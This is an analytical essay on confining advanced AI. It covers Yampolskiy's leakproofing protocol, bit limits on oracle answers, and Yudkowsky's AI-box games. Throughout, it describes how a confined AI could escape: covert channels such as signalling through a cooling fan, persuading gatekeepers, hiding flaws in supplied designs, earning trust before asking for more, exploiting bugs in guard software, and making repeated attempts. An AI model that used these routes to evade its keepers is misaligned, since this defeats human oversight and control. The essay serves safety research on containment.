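Chalmers has AI+ in mind here as well as AI, so this answerer could be more intelligent than any human. It is safer because it has no goals. His strongest claim about confinement assumes that the machine is an AI++, vastly more intelligent than we are, and that it wants to get out. Before he turns to leakproofing, he says that he will assume from then on that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, and he admits that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

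Chalmers isn't sure that anyone could build a capable question-answering system without goals, because the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. He worries more that the approach is "likely to be unstable in the long run". He thinks there will probably eventually be AIs with cognitive capacities like ours, if only because people have copied a brain's workings in a computer. Once people enhance those systems, they will have autonomous AIs to deal with anyway. Beyond this, he says only that limited systems might be a useful first step, and that there is perhaps a case for building them before autonomous ones.

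This instability doesn't come from a fault in the answerer, which could go on answering questions harmlessly for a century while somebody else built an autonomous AI. In a public conversation published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Chalmers gave a more direct reason to expect that agents would replace answerers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the conversation that people should build intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. In an essay, he had compared such a tool to Google Maps, which shows a route but leaves the driving to a person. Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. Tesla had already added a button that let the car follow the route by itself, within limits. He argued that in war and on the stock market, humans would be too slow to act on a machine's advice, and the incentives to let it act directly would be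 so strong that autonomy would be "very hard to avoid".

In that version, the owners turn the question-answering machine itself into an agent by connecting its answers to something that carries them out. The machine needn't persuade anyone or even be very intelligent, as the car's navigation system shows. Dennett replied that if Chalmers was right about this, we were in for a very bad future.

Chalmers also doubts that confinement can last. In his 2012 reply, he says Yampolskiy held that people should never release a confined AI, even with reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ anyway as technology progresses, and it is presumably better if the first one is benign. The order could matter a great deal, because existing AI+ systems might be able to control a later one, as he suggested in 2010.

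This forecast doesn't depend on any machine escaping, since a developer could decide not to use a box. Under this forecast, confinement is temporary and gives people time to find out which systems they should release. They would need to trust what they observed, but a system clever enough to guess what they hoped to see could mislead them.

### Could intelligence grow in a sealed world?

The scheme assumes that intelligence could develop inside a virtual world. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen denies this in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues from the situated and embodied view of cognition, which holds that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement. A closed system, such as a brain in a vat, has no such exchange, so he concludes that intelligence could not arise there. He expects superhuman intelligence only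 as a distributed, self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

If this is correct, a leakproof world would be safe, but only because nothing very intelligent would develop in it. No one could box a Global Brain either, because the people who might confine it would be part of it.

Chalmers replies that nothing in his argument for an intelligence explosion equates intelligence with information processing. If embodiment and culture are crucial, developers could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain, though the simulation would take more computing power. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answers that Heylighen's only reason is that values require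 a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

This is a good defense of the claim that human-level AI is possible, but it makes leakproofing harder. Giving the AI a robot body in our world means giving up the virtual one, and Chalmers thinks the risks of embodied AI are especially significant. A simulated environment keeps the AI confined, but the more closely it resembles ours, the more the AI can learn about us. A copy of human culture would include our languages, stories and weaknesses, which an AI++ could use to work out how to get released.

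The inhabitants might instead develop their own culture, which would let in much less. But Martin Budden, another commenter on Wood's post, worried in 2009 that an intelligence that evolved without contact with us might be so alien that we could hardly interact with it. Its keepers would then find it hard to judge whether it was benign.

Heylighen's objection is also limited to intelligence that arises in a closed system, so it offers no reassurance about a machine that learned from the outside world before being confined. An oracle isn't fully closed either, since it receives questions and might have a library to consult.

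Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, later took a bolder line on embodiment, arguing that thinking doesn't require senses or a body. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything, and finds no clear obstacle to its doing arithmetic, thinking that it exists, or supposing that something causes its thoughts. He accepts that some thought does depend on the body. A pure thinker could not fully grasp the concept of red, and arguably could not think about particular people. A being that also received language could come to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as we think about people we have only read about in newspapers.

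Even if such a thinker is possible, it might not be able to develop unaided in a sealed computer, so Heylighen could accept Chalmers's conclusion and keep his own objection. But the contrast between the two beings matters for confinement. A mind with no input might suspect that something outside had made it, but it would know nothing specific about its keepers. If they gave it human writing, it could learn a great deal about them, even if it had never had eyes or a body.

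## Yampolskiy: confining a superintelligence with ideas from computer security

Chalmers concluded that nobody could keep a superintelligence sealed in a virtual world if it wanted to get out. Yampolskiy came to the problem from computer security, where people have long had to run programs they don't fully trust. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, he tries to state Chalmers's problem formally and proposes a protocol for a more secure box. He hopes it might delay potential harm from the singularity, the upheaval that would follow an intelligence explosion, while letting people benefit from the superintelligence.

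### Lampson's problem and Yampolskiy's

The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the original confinement problem in 1973, and it concerned ordinary programs. Suppose a small firm pays to use somebody else's payroll program. The program has to read every employee's salary, and the firm wants to be sure it won't pass them on to its author. The program doesn't need to be clever to leak the salaries, because its author can decide in advance what it should send and how.

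Yampolskiy replaces the program with an AI. He defines the AI Confinement Problem as keeping an "artificially intelligent entity" in an environment where it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorised the exchange. An AI that breaks this rule has escaped.

A legitimate channel is one that the designers provided for communication, such as the screen where the payroll program displays its totals. A program can misuse it by making the output carry more information than it should. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code. Finding such a channel takes no more than human ingenuity, since Yampolskiy thought of the fan himself.

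The two problems differ in who is in danger. Lampson's firm can safely read its own payroll and would be hurt only by a message to an outsider, whereas an oracle's keepers may be in danger from the answers they asked for. Closing every covert channel would not remove that danger, so Yampolskiy also had to restrict what the AI could say through the permitted channel. His definition forbids unauthorised exchange in both directions, which fits Chalmers's advice to stop information from leaking in.

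### Computer viruses and superintelligence

The definition sets no minimum level of ability. Under it, a spam filter that leaked its users' addresses would have escaped, if spam filters count as AI.

Yampolskiy also considers weak programs in discussing what he calls hazardous software, which includes viruses, spyware and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones). He points out that software already controls people's pay, credit histories and traffic lights, so a single serious design flaw could be disastrous for millions of people. Hazardous software can cause harm directly or sabotage the legitimate programs that critical systems rely on. He then imagines an artificially intelligent virus, which he expects would pose risks not yet seen from malware of "subhuman intelligence". The journal's page for *Leakproofing the Singularity* lists "Hazardous Intelligent Software" among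 the keywords, next to "Oracle AI".

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that systems below human level were unlikely to pose much of a threat. Yampolskiy begins with programs far below human level that already do damage, and he expects intelligence to make them more harmful. The two positions may only reflect different standards, since Armstrong's concern was existential risk. Even so, someone who accepted Armstrong's view might not worry about confinement until machines came close to human ability, while someone who accepted Yampolskiy's would confine them from the start, as people already do with suspicious software.

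In a later article for The Conversation, Yampolskiy again compared containing a dangerous AI to controlling self-replicating viruses. According to a Big Think news summary, he proposed trapping AI inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer that limit a program's access to the real one.

The protocol itself, however, is meant for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy writes that implementing it correctly would in effect give people access to a superintelligent oracle. In the confinement chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016), he titles the section on communication "How to Safely Communicate With a Superintelligence". Armstrong and Yampolskiy also started from superintelligent systems in *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*.

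The book's headings group possible escapes into types that would require very different abilities. An attack on system resources is close to what computer viruses already do, while social engineering takes some understanding of people. Attacks "beyond current physics", another of Yampolskiy's headings, would presumably require a machine that knew more science than we do. Under "external causes of escape", the AI's ability might not matter at all, since a thief could break in and copy even an unintelligent machine.

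In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy gives more of his reasons for worrying about superintelligence. The paradox is that people fear a superintelligent machine will be too dumb to have common sense. If someone ordered it to make everyone happy, it might lobotomize them all, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or kill them so that nobody would be left to be unhappy. A weaker machine could misread the order just as badly, and probably more often, but it couldn't do these things to the whole human race. This fear therefore depends on the machine's power as well as its lack of common sense.

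In the same paper, Yampolskiy doubts that bringing AI under human laws and customs would make it safe, because any "even slightly intelligent machine" would find the loopholes at least as well as people do. He doesn't argue for this claim, and it's hard to believe if one takes "slightly" literally, since finding a good tax loophole usually takes a trained lawyer. But the remark suggests that he expected trouble well before machines became superintelligent.

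### What an oracle knows and what it may say

Yampolskiy's oracles range from one that can answer anything to a single-topic expert limited to "yes", "no" or "unknown". Both the oracle's knowledge and its freedom to speak vary along this range, but developers could set them separately. They could restrict a machine that had read every book in the world to saying yes or no, or let a program that knew only about bridges write long essays on them. Like the fluid-flow oracle, the bridge program would become less safe if it learned about people, but a limit on the form of the answers still applies however much the oracle learns.

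Yampolskiy also mentions limits taken from works of fiction. One, which he credits to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, is to restrict an AI's intelligence so that it never becomes superintelligent. Another is a legal requirement to erase a machine's memory after every job. Capping an AI's intelligence would keep it in the range where Chalmers had some hope for confinement, but developers would need a way to measure intelligence, and they would have to give up the superintelligent oracle that Yampolskiy hoped to make available.

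Yampolskiy was also wary of unrestricted speech from a machine that was merely fast. He quotes Vinge, who asks readers to imagine being locked at home with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that speed, an hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. The prisoner needs only ordinary human intelligence, but must be able to give advice.

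### Safe questions

Yampolskiy's protocol rules out asking the AI for advice. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, he warns that open-ended questions give an AI opportunities for social engineering, and he proposes that people ask only "safe questions", which have restricted answers that a person could find without the superintelligence's help. If a question is in doubt, a group of experts can review it before anyone puts it to the AI.

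He gives the example of a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer. The scientist could develop and test either one without the AI, but each would take about three years of hard work, and they seem equally likely to succeed. If the scientist tries the wrong one first, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. So the scientist asks the AI which to try first.

Yampolskiy considers this question safe because both answers are equally likely to be correct, a human could answer it without the AI, and the reply is a single bit, which makes it hard to hide anything in it. He compares the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test.

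The value of this luck is easy to work out. Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses at random has a 50% chance of losing three years, so the expected delay is 1.5 years. If the oracle is right with probability *p*, the expected delay is 3(1 − *p*) years. The expected saving is the difference between the two:

1.5 − 3(1 − *p*) = 3(*p* − 0.5) years.

An oracle that is right 70% of the time saves 0.6 years on average, one that is right 90% of the time saves 1.2, and a perfect one saves 1.5. Any oracle that does better than chance saves some time, so the benefit doesn't require superintelligence or even human-level intelligence. A statistical program trained on the results of past drug trials might be right 70% of the time without understanding much about anything else.

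The result depends on the equal odds, so a weak oracle is most useful where people know least. If the scientist already has a favorite that is right with probability *q*, following the oracle saves 3(*p* − *q*) years. With *q* at 0.8, always following an oracle that is right 70% of the time would waste about 0.3 years on average, though the scientist could still combine its answer with other evidence.

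Yampolskiy claims that asking the oracle can only speed up progress and will not change the outcome. This is too strong, because it assumes that the oracle is at least as accurate as a coin flip. A malicious oracle that always named the wrong cure would delay success by an average of 1.5 years compared with guessing, at least until the scientists noticed and began doing the opposite. The claim also assumes that only one cure works. If both work but one has worse side effects, a laboratory might develop whichever it tested first and never return to the other, so the AI's one-bit answer would determine which medicine patients took.

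Even so, the possible loss in his example is limited, and people would eventually discover it. They would also learn how far to trust the oracle, because every trial checks an answer. This could take a while if the oracle is weak. It takes about forty checked answers to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an oracle that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, and few scientists will complete forty trials that each take three years.

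### How much a short answer can carry

The last of Yampolskiy's reasons, that the reply fits into one bit, has a simple mathematical basis. If an oracle gives *n* answers and chooses each from *k* options, there are *kⁿ* possible sequences of answers. A message can only be a choice among those sequences, so the answers carry at most

log₂(*kⁿ*) = *n* · log₂(*k*) bits.

The table below compares some short answers with a free reply of 1,000 characters, where the oracle can choose each character from the 95 on a standard English keyboard.

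| What the oracle may send | Possible messages | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One answer of yes, no or unknown | 3 | about 1.6 |
| Ten yes/no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| Twenty three-way answers | about 3.5 billion | about 32 |
| A text of 1,000 characters | about 10 to the power of 1,978 | about 6,570 |

Computers commonly use eight bits to store a character, so twenty three-way answers could hold about four characters, which is too few for a persuasive speech. A cleverer sender might find a more efficient code, but no code can increase the number of possible answer sequences. The formula therefore gives the same limit for a spam filter, a human prisoner and an AI++.

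The limit applies only if the keepers have counted all the options. Refusing to answer is an extra option, and so is choosing when to reply, because a person could read something into a fast or slow answer. The limit also rises with every question. Ten yes/no answers a day would add up to 3,650 bits in a year, or about 456 characters, which is enough for a short letter. To use them for a secret message, the oracle would need a reader who knew the code, and its answers would have to fit both the message and the questions. But keepers who want a firm limit have to set it for the machine's whole confinement, including the answers it gives to other people.

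Allowing only safe questions therefore restricts communication with an AI about as much as possible. James Babcock cited *Leakproofing the Singularity* for "the strictest possible policy" in slides for a talk hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He explained that a few bits of output leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. He did not recommend the policy for every system. He thought that the outputs people could safely look at would depend on how persuasive the AI might be, and that the classifiers of the time, programs that sort things into categories, posed no risk. Yampolskiy's protocol doesn't require anyone to estimate an AI's persuasiveness, which is a considerable advantage when the AI might be hiding its abilities.

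### Is the protocol verifiably secure?

Yampolskiy believes his protocol is "verifiably secure against information leaking" even if the AI has a full description of it. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have similarly assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works, and have kept only the key secret. The channel limit passes this test easily, because knowing about a limit of twenty answers doesn't let an oracle give more.

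This supports the claim for the channel that carries the answers. To rule out covert channels, however, the keepers would have to find every part of the machine that could affect the outside world and show that none of them could carry a signal. The cooling fan is easy to deal with once somebody has thought of it, but a list of known channels doesn't prove that there are no others, and a more intelligent AI is more likely to find one that the keepers missed. The security of the whole box therefore still depends partly on the AI's intelligence.

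Yampolskiy also wants all supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI to go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it. By his account, Armstrong had earlier suggested connecting a superintelligence to people through a chain of AIs instead, each weaker than the one above it, down to the human level. Yampolskiy objects that a link in this chain might be unable to judge a more intelligent mind, and that messages could lose their meaning on the way down.

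A guard that is an unintelligent program can't feel pity or hope for a reward, so social engineering won't work on it. But programs have bugs, which an attacker can exploit without persuading anybody. Human hackers do this all the time, so the weakness would matter even if the confined AI were no better than a good programmer. A very simple guard is safer because people can check every line of it. They could probably do that for a program that passes on a yes or a no, but it would be much harder for all the software needed to maintain the AI.

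Even a perfect limit on how much information gets out does not limit the harm that information can do. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty carries one bit, but it can send a person to prison. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) shows formally that, for leaks between strategic agents, a bound on leaked information need not give any comparable bound on the worst-case damage.

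Yampolskiy's other conditions offer some protection here. Scientists who are undecided between two cures, and can eventually test both, can recover from a bad answer, but the conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose engineers have designed two superintelligent AIs, believe that exactly one of them is safe, and can't decide which. They ask a confined oracle which to switch on first. The answer is a single bit, both answers seem equally likely, and the engineers might be able to settle the question themselves after years of study. But if the oracle lies and they act on its answer, they may not get a second attempt. The expert reviewers would have to reject this question, which would require a further rule that people must be able to survive a wrong answer.

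### Which questions would qualify?

The restrictions rule out most of what people would want to ask an oracle. People couldn't ask it to invent a cure, because the possible replies would be endless, or to explain why one cure was better than another. They also couldn't ask about anything beyond human ability, so there would be little reason to build a superintelligence to answer the questions that remained.

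Some of the questions that Yampolskiy's conditions still allow could be very valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which works, and enough staff to test one a week. On average, the staff would test about 511 failures first, which would take nearly ten years. An oracle could identify the right compound with ten yes/no answers, by saying each time whether it was in the first half of those remaining. Each question meets Yampolskiy's conditions, because both answers are equally likely and the staff could find the answer themselves by testing.

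Ability matters more here than with the two cures, because all ten answers have to be right. If its errors are independent, an oracle that answers each question correctly 90% of the time will identify the correct compound only about 35% of the time. At 70% accuracy it will succeed less than 3% of the time, though that is still far better than the one chance in 1,024 of succeeding by guessing. This is a good reason to want a strong oracle even under Yampolskiy's rules, but the value grows gradually with ability and doesn't start at any particular level of intelligence.

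Safe questions therefore work best for searching through options that people have already listed and can check. People could get many of these savings in other ways. A rich enough funder could test both cancer cures at the same time, and the oracle's answer would then save the cost of one trial but no time. The objection that few useful questions qualify holds for most of what people would ask, but it doesn't show that the protocol is useless.

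### The pressure to ask for more

The other main objection is that people wouldn't keep to the rules. Someone who has saved ten years with a ten-bit answer will naturally be tempted to ask for a paragraph. An oracle that wanted to get out might only need to give excellent answers and wait, because its record would be the best reason to trust it with longer ones. It would have to plan ahead and hide its purpose, but it wouldn't have to get anything past the channel limit.

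Competition could also loosen the rules, without any scheming by the AI. A company that limited its system to yes-or-no answers would have to compete with others that let theirs write reports. Yampolskiy later accepted much of this. In *The AGI containment problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramàr and Yampolskiy judged that earlier containment proposals, including Yampolskiy's own, seemed too burdensome for projects under competitive pressure. Babcock's slides for MIRI likewise list the few-bits policy under expensive strategies.

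This pressure exists at every level of ability, because customers would rather have a report than a yes or no even from a weak system. It doesn't refute the claim of verifiable security, which was about the protocol as written, but anyone estimating the chance of an escape also has to consider whether operators will follow the protocol. Competition leads people to loosen the rules, and Armstrong and his co-authors expected the same kind of competition to push projects with limited oracles towards stronger ones.

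### Buying time

Yampolskiy never presented confinement as a permanent solution. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, he notes that other researchers were very sceptical about confining a superintelligence for long, but that nobody had proved it impossible with mathematical certainty. He compares confinement to prisons, which make society safer even though some people have escaped from maximum-security ones.

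The prison comparison suits weaker systems better. Prison guards are about as intelligent as the prisoners, and the police can usually catch a prisoner who escapes. Neither would be true of a superintelligence, and even one escape might be too many. Yampolskiy seems to have partly recognized this, because he expects short-term relief "especially in the early stages" of truly intelligent machines. Chalmers similarly thought confinement had better prospects with early systems. Unlike Chalmers, Yampolskiy had a method that let the keepers ask the system questions.

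He also argues that confinement is a practical topic to work on because other scientists were likely to take it seriously. It draws on fields such as network security, computer viruses and the detection of hidden messages, where research was already well funded and easy to publish. A worldwide ban on AI research, by contrast, would need a global government to pass and enforce it.

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy still thinks it unlikely that anyone could confine an AI securely for long. He hopes the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution to the dangers of superintelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2022) was less hopeful about a permanent solution, arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. If he is right, confinement would provide only a delay and whatever people learn during it, which might include a reason not to build the machine.

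## Is human-level ability enough to talk one's way out?

Yampolskiy limited the AI to safe questions because he feared that an AI free to talk would persuade somebody to release it. He and Armstrong supported that fear with the same evidence, a few games in which a human played the AI. If a person can talk his way out of a box, human-level intelligence might be enough for a machine to do the same.

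### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky began the games in 2002 because people kept telling him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if it sat in sealed hardware and could only exchange text with its programmers. He thought this might work for an AI dumber than a human, but that one beyond human ability, which he called "transhuman", would make its keepers want to let it out. When some people answered that they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds, he offered to play the AI himself over a private chat channel for at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper if he failed to get out.

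Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both released him. Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he won the first and lost the other two. That makes the three wins in five that Armstrong and Yampolskiy report. (Armstrong mentions a $10 reward for holding out as though it applied to every game, but it applied only to the first.)

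The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules from the start. The AI player may lie and may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does escaping through a blueprint or an internet connection. Gatekeepers may argue, drop out of character or refuse without giving a reason, but they must keep talking until the time is up.

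Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced. He has never published any of his transcripts.

### What five games can support

The games are good evidence against the claim that nobody could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper. One release is enough to refute that claim, and there were three. The evidence depends on the players' honesty, but the first two gatekeepers had argued for the claim and had no obvious reason to lie.

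The five games are much weaker evidence of how often a human would succeed. If each game was an independent trial with the same chance of release, three wins in five give an estimated chance of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. A player with a true success rate of 15% would win at least three games in about one of every 38 sets of five, and a player with a true rate of 95% would win three or fewer in about one of every 44.

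Even that wide range depends on the five games being alike, but their stakes differed. Yudkowsky won both small-stakes games and only one of the three large-stakes games. Perhaps money makes gatekeepers more careful, but if the two losses were distributed at random among the five games, there would be a 30% chance that both were in large-stakes games.

The gatekeepers also weren't a random sample of people who might guard a real AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how a transhuman AI would persuade them. They sound stubborn, but they were interested enough in his ideas to discuss them with him for hours. Some later games have a similar weakness. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the two players lived together. Justin Corwin's games were better in this respect. According to *AI Boxing*,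 an overview on the forum LessWrong, he played 26 games against people he had approached himself and won many but not all. His games had no time limit, so his results can't simply be combined with Yudkowsky's.

### How the game differs from a real box

Some of the rules made Yudkowsky's task easier than a real AI's would be. The gatekeeper had sole authority over the release and could not consult friends. A gatekeeper who asked for a week to think could be told at once that the week had passed. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost. A commenter on it said that with a real AI he would often want to think overnight and ask other smart people for their opinion.

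The rules also let the AI player invent achievements. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say it has provided one, and both must treat it as real. The player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the cure or on the AI's source code. Yudkowsky therefore argued with human skill but could bargain with the resources of a superintelligence. A real human-level AI would have to produce the cure. This makes the games less informative about human-level AI than they first appear, although the gatekeeper was always free not to care about the cure.

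Other rules made Yudkowsky's task harder. He had two hours, while a real AI might have months and could hide an escape route in a design that people built for it. His gatekeepers also knew they were talking to a man and only had to keep saying no. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that the rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, and wrote a new set that forbids this. Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to stay engaged, but that is hard to enforce through a chat window.

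It's not clear whether the low stakes make a gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade. Releasing a pretend AI harms nobody, so a gatekeeper might give in out of curiosity or because an argument was clever. But a pretend AI can't save anyone's life either, while a real one might persuade a gatekeeper by offering to cure their sick child.

Without transcripts, nobody outside the games can tell how much these differences mattered. A gatekeeper might have yielded to an argument that would work on any guard, or to one that works only in a game. An example of the second kind is that a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI seriously. Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's readers, suggested that before the game, other people could question the gatekeeper in public and offer reasons to keep the AI in its box. They would then know how committed the gatekeeper had been, even if they never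 learned what changed his mind.

Experience outside the games gives some reason to doubt that human-level ability is enough. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half and describes it as surprising that a few hours of talk could so often undo a commitment. The essay uses the hypothetical example of Yudkowsky himself being locked up. Prisons hold many persuasive people, and few of them talk a guard into letting them out. But a guard who can unlock a door usually has no right to release anyone, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had both the ability and the right.

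How a project divides the authority to release an AI could matter as much as the AI's persuasiveness. Suppose an AI has an independent 60% chance of winning over each of three keepers. It gets out about 94% of the time if any one of them can release it, but only about 22% of the time if all three must agree. In practice the keepers wouldn't be independent, because one who had changed sides could help persuade the rest. Yudkowsky suggested games with committees of gatekeepers as a possible extension, but said he didn't have time to run them.

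### Two verdicts from Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy described the games differently in his two papers of 2012. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, he writes that Yudkowsky had done more than any other researcher to discredit the AI box, by demonstrating that "even human level intelligence is sufficient to escape". In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, he calls the games "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement".

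The two verdicts are compatible up to a point. A demonstration can show that something is possible without being a controlled experiment, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also said that the players were trying to resolve a disputed question, not to play a fair game. But if "sufficient" means that a human-level AI could be counted on to get out, the games don't support that claim, since Yudkowsky lost twice. They show that one arrangement, with a single gatekeeper who talks freely and can release the AI on his own, is unsafe against at least one person, but not that confinement is impossible.

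### From Yudkowsky to a real oracle

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong treats the games as a lower bound on an oracle's ability to talk its way out. Yudkowsky got out with only human intelligence, so a real oracle "should be much more skilled at this". Armstrong also asks readers to put themselves in the oracle's place. He writes that most people can think of three or four plausible ways to get out, and that the oracle would think of those and better ones. Some of these would break the rules of Yudkowsky's game. For example, the oracle could supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

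The inference is reasonable for a superintelligence with good social skills, but less secure for the weakest oracles that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cover, which have only human-equivalent intelligence. Yudkowsky was an unusually committed debater who had thought about this subject for years. A machine that argued like an average adult would probably do worse, unless it had some other advantage.

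Armstrong thinks a human-level AI would have several advantages over a person simply because it would run on a computer. If it could reason a thousand times faster than a person, it could work out every reply with care, and Armstrong expects this to improve its social skills considerably. It could also consult vast amounts of stored data before answering, without a delay that a human would notice.

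Copying is another advantage, because developers need to train an AI in a skill only once and can then make as many copies as they like. If the AI gets tired or loses motivation as people do, they can save it at its peak and reload that version whenever it flags. They could also choose versions saved when the AI was working especially well in a group. Armstrong imagines joining such AIs, each with a different skill, into a "super-committee", an idea he takes from Carl Shulman. Human committees are slow partly because their members can't share information quickly, a problem this one wouldn't have. He therefore asks readers to picture an oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed.

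A committee of copies could plausibly turn human-level ability into superhuman persuasion. It could rehearse, with one copy playing the gatekeeper while the others tried out arguments. It could have a psychologist, a lawyer and a novelist discuss every sentence before sending it. If it was also better than people at technical work, as Armstrong expects, it would have something real to offer the gatekeeper.

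These advantages have limits. Extra thinking time doesn't give the AI more information about the person it is talking to. It still gets only one reply per message, and a thousand hours spent thinking about a short "no" may not reveal much. Rehearsing against a copy helps only as far as the copy resembles the gatekeeper. The AI's owners also control many of these advantages, because an AI in a box can't get faster hardware, add a library or reload itself at its best moment. A human-level oracle would have these powers mainly because its owners had provided them to get better answers.

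An oracle in regular use could try repeatedly to talk its way out, an advantage that doesn't depend on hardware. If each conversation had a 15% chance of success, the bottom of the range for Yudkowsky's games, the oracle would have about an 80% chance of getting out within ten independent conversations. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a keeper who had resisted nine times would probably resist a tenth, and the keepers might shut down an oracle after its first attempt. Even so, an oracle that could keep trying might not need to be as persuasive as Yudkowsky.

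### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took the argument from speed much further. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, which Yampolskiy quotes, the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its human masters. If it took five years to talk its way out, less than three minutes would pass for them.

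The table below shows how much time a fast mind would have at the speed Armstrong suggests and at Vinge's.

| Time outside the box | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds, to read a short message | about 2.8 hours | about 116 days |
| Two hours, the minimum for Yudkowsky's first games | about 83 days | about 228 years |
| One week | about 19 years | about 19,000 years |

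The prisoner looks formidable on these figures, but it would also have to wait a long time for people. It would wait nearly four months for a master to read a single message, and longer than recorded human history if the master took a week to carry out its advice. Speed gives the prisoner almost unlimited time to prepare, but no more chances to see how people react. Vinge thought that such a mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. As Armstrong suggests, the owners might then reload a fresh copy, which would have to start again unless it could read its predecessor's notes.

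Vinge counts such a mind as a form of superintelligence, and Armstrong and his co-authors' definition would allow this too, but Chalmers would class it as plain AI. So Vinge's argument can support either the view that human-level AI is dangerous or the view that superintelligence is, depending on the definition.

### What this does to the human-level minimum

The same ambiguity affects the human-equivalent minimum that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set. If "human-equivalent" describes how well the machine thinks, an oracle at the minimum could still achieve much more than a person, which gives them good reason to worry about it. If it describes what the machine can achieve, an oracle at the minimum is no more persuasive than a person, even with fast hardware. The case for worrying about that oracle depends much more heavily on Yudkowsky's five games. Much later experiments on how well language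 models persuade people are more useful here.

The first reading fits Armstrong's discussion of a "human-comparable" mind better, because he lists the mind's advantages as additions to ordinary human ability. But it makes the minimum harder to defend. If speed, data and copying can make an average mind as persuasive as a brilliant one, they might also make a slightly below-average mind as persuasive as an average one. A machine that reasoned like a bright twelve-year-old would be below the minimum, but with 83 days to prepare for a two-hour conversation and a library on human psychology, it might still negotiate better than many adults.

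There must be some limit to what extra thinking time can do for a mind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years, and he evidently doubts it. Extra time can't supply the abilities the dog lacks. Somewhere between a dog and a human adult, a mind becomes capable enough for extra time to make it persuasive. That point could be below human level, and neither Vinge nor Armstrong tries to locate it.

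Developers who don't know how capable an AI must be to talk its way out could design precautions that don't assume a minimum level of ability. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) took this approach, meaning their guidelines for software containers to cover "intelligent programs of all levels". They wanted the containers to protect against social engineering as well as leaks and cyberattacks.

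## Which of the arguments need superhuman ability

Persuading a gatekeeper is only one of the ways an oracle could do harm. *Thinking inside the box* critiques a range of methods for controlling an oracle, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* sorts them into three groups: capability control, which limits what the oracle can do or know; motivational control, which shapes its goals; and checks that might catch it misbehaving. Only some of the worries behind these methods depend on the oracle being cleverer than its keepers; others would apply even to simple software such as a spreadsheet.

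Many of the arguments also need the oracle to have a motive, such as getting out of the box or collecting a reward. Motive is separate from ability, because a highly intelligent machine might have no goals, and developers can train a very simple program to seek a reward.

### Walls, simulated worlds and resets

For the physical box, Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions. An oracle might hack a very advanced lock with a blinking light, he writes, but without limbs it couldn't kick down a wall. The wall protects about equally well against a dull oracle and a brilliant one, but the lock gets less reliable as the oracle gets better at finding flaws in it.

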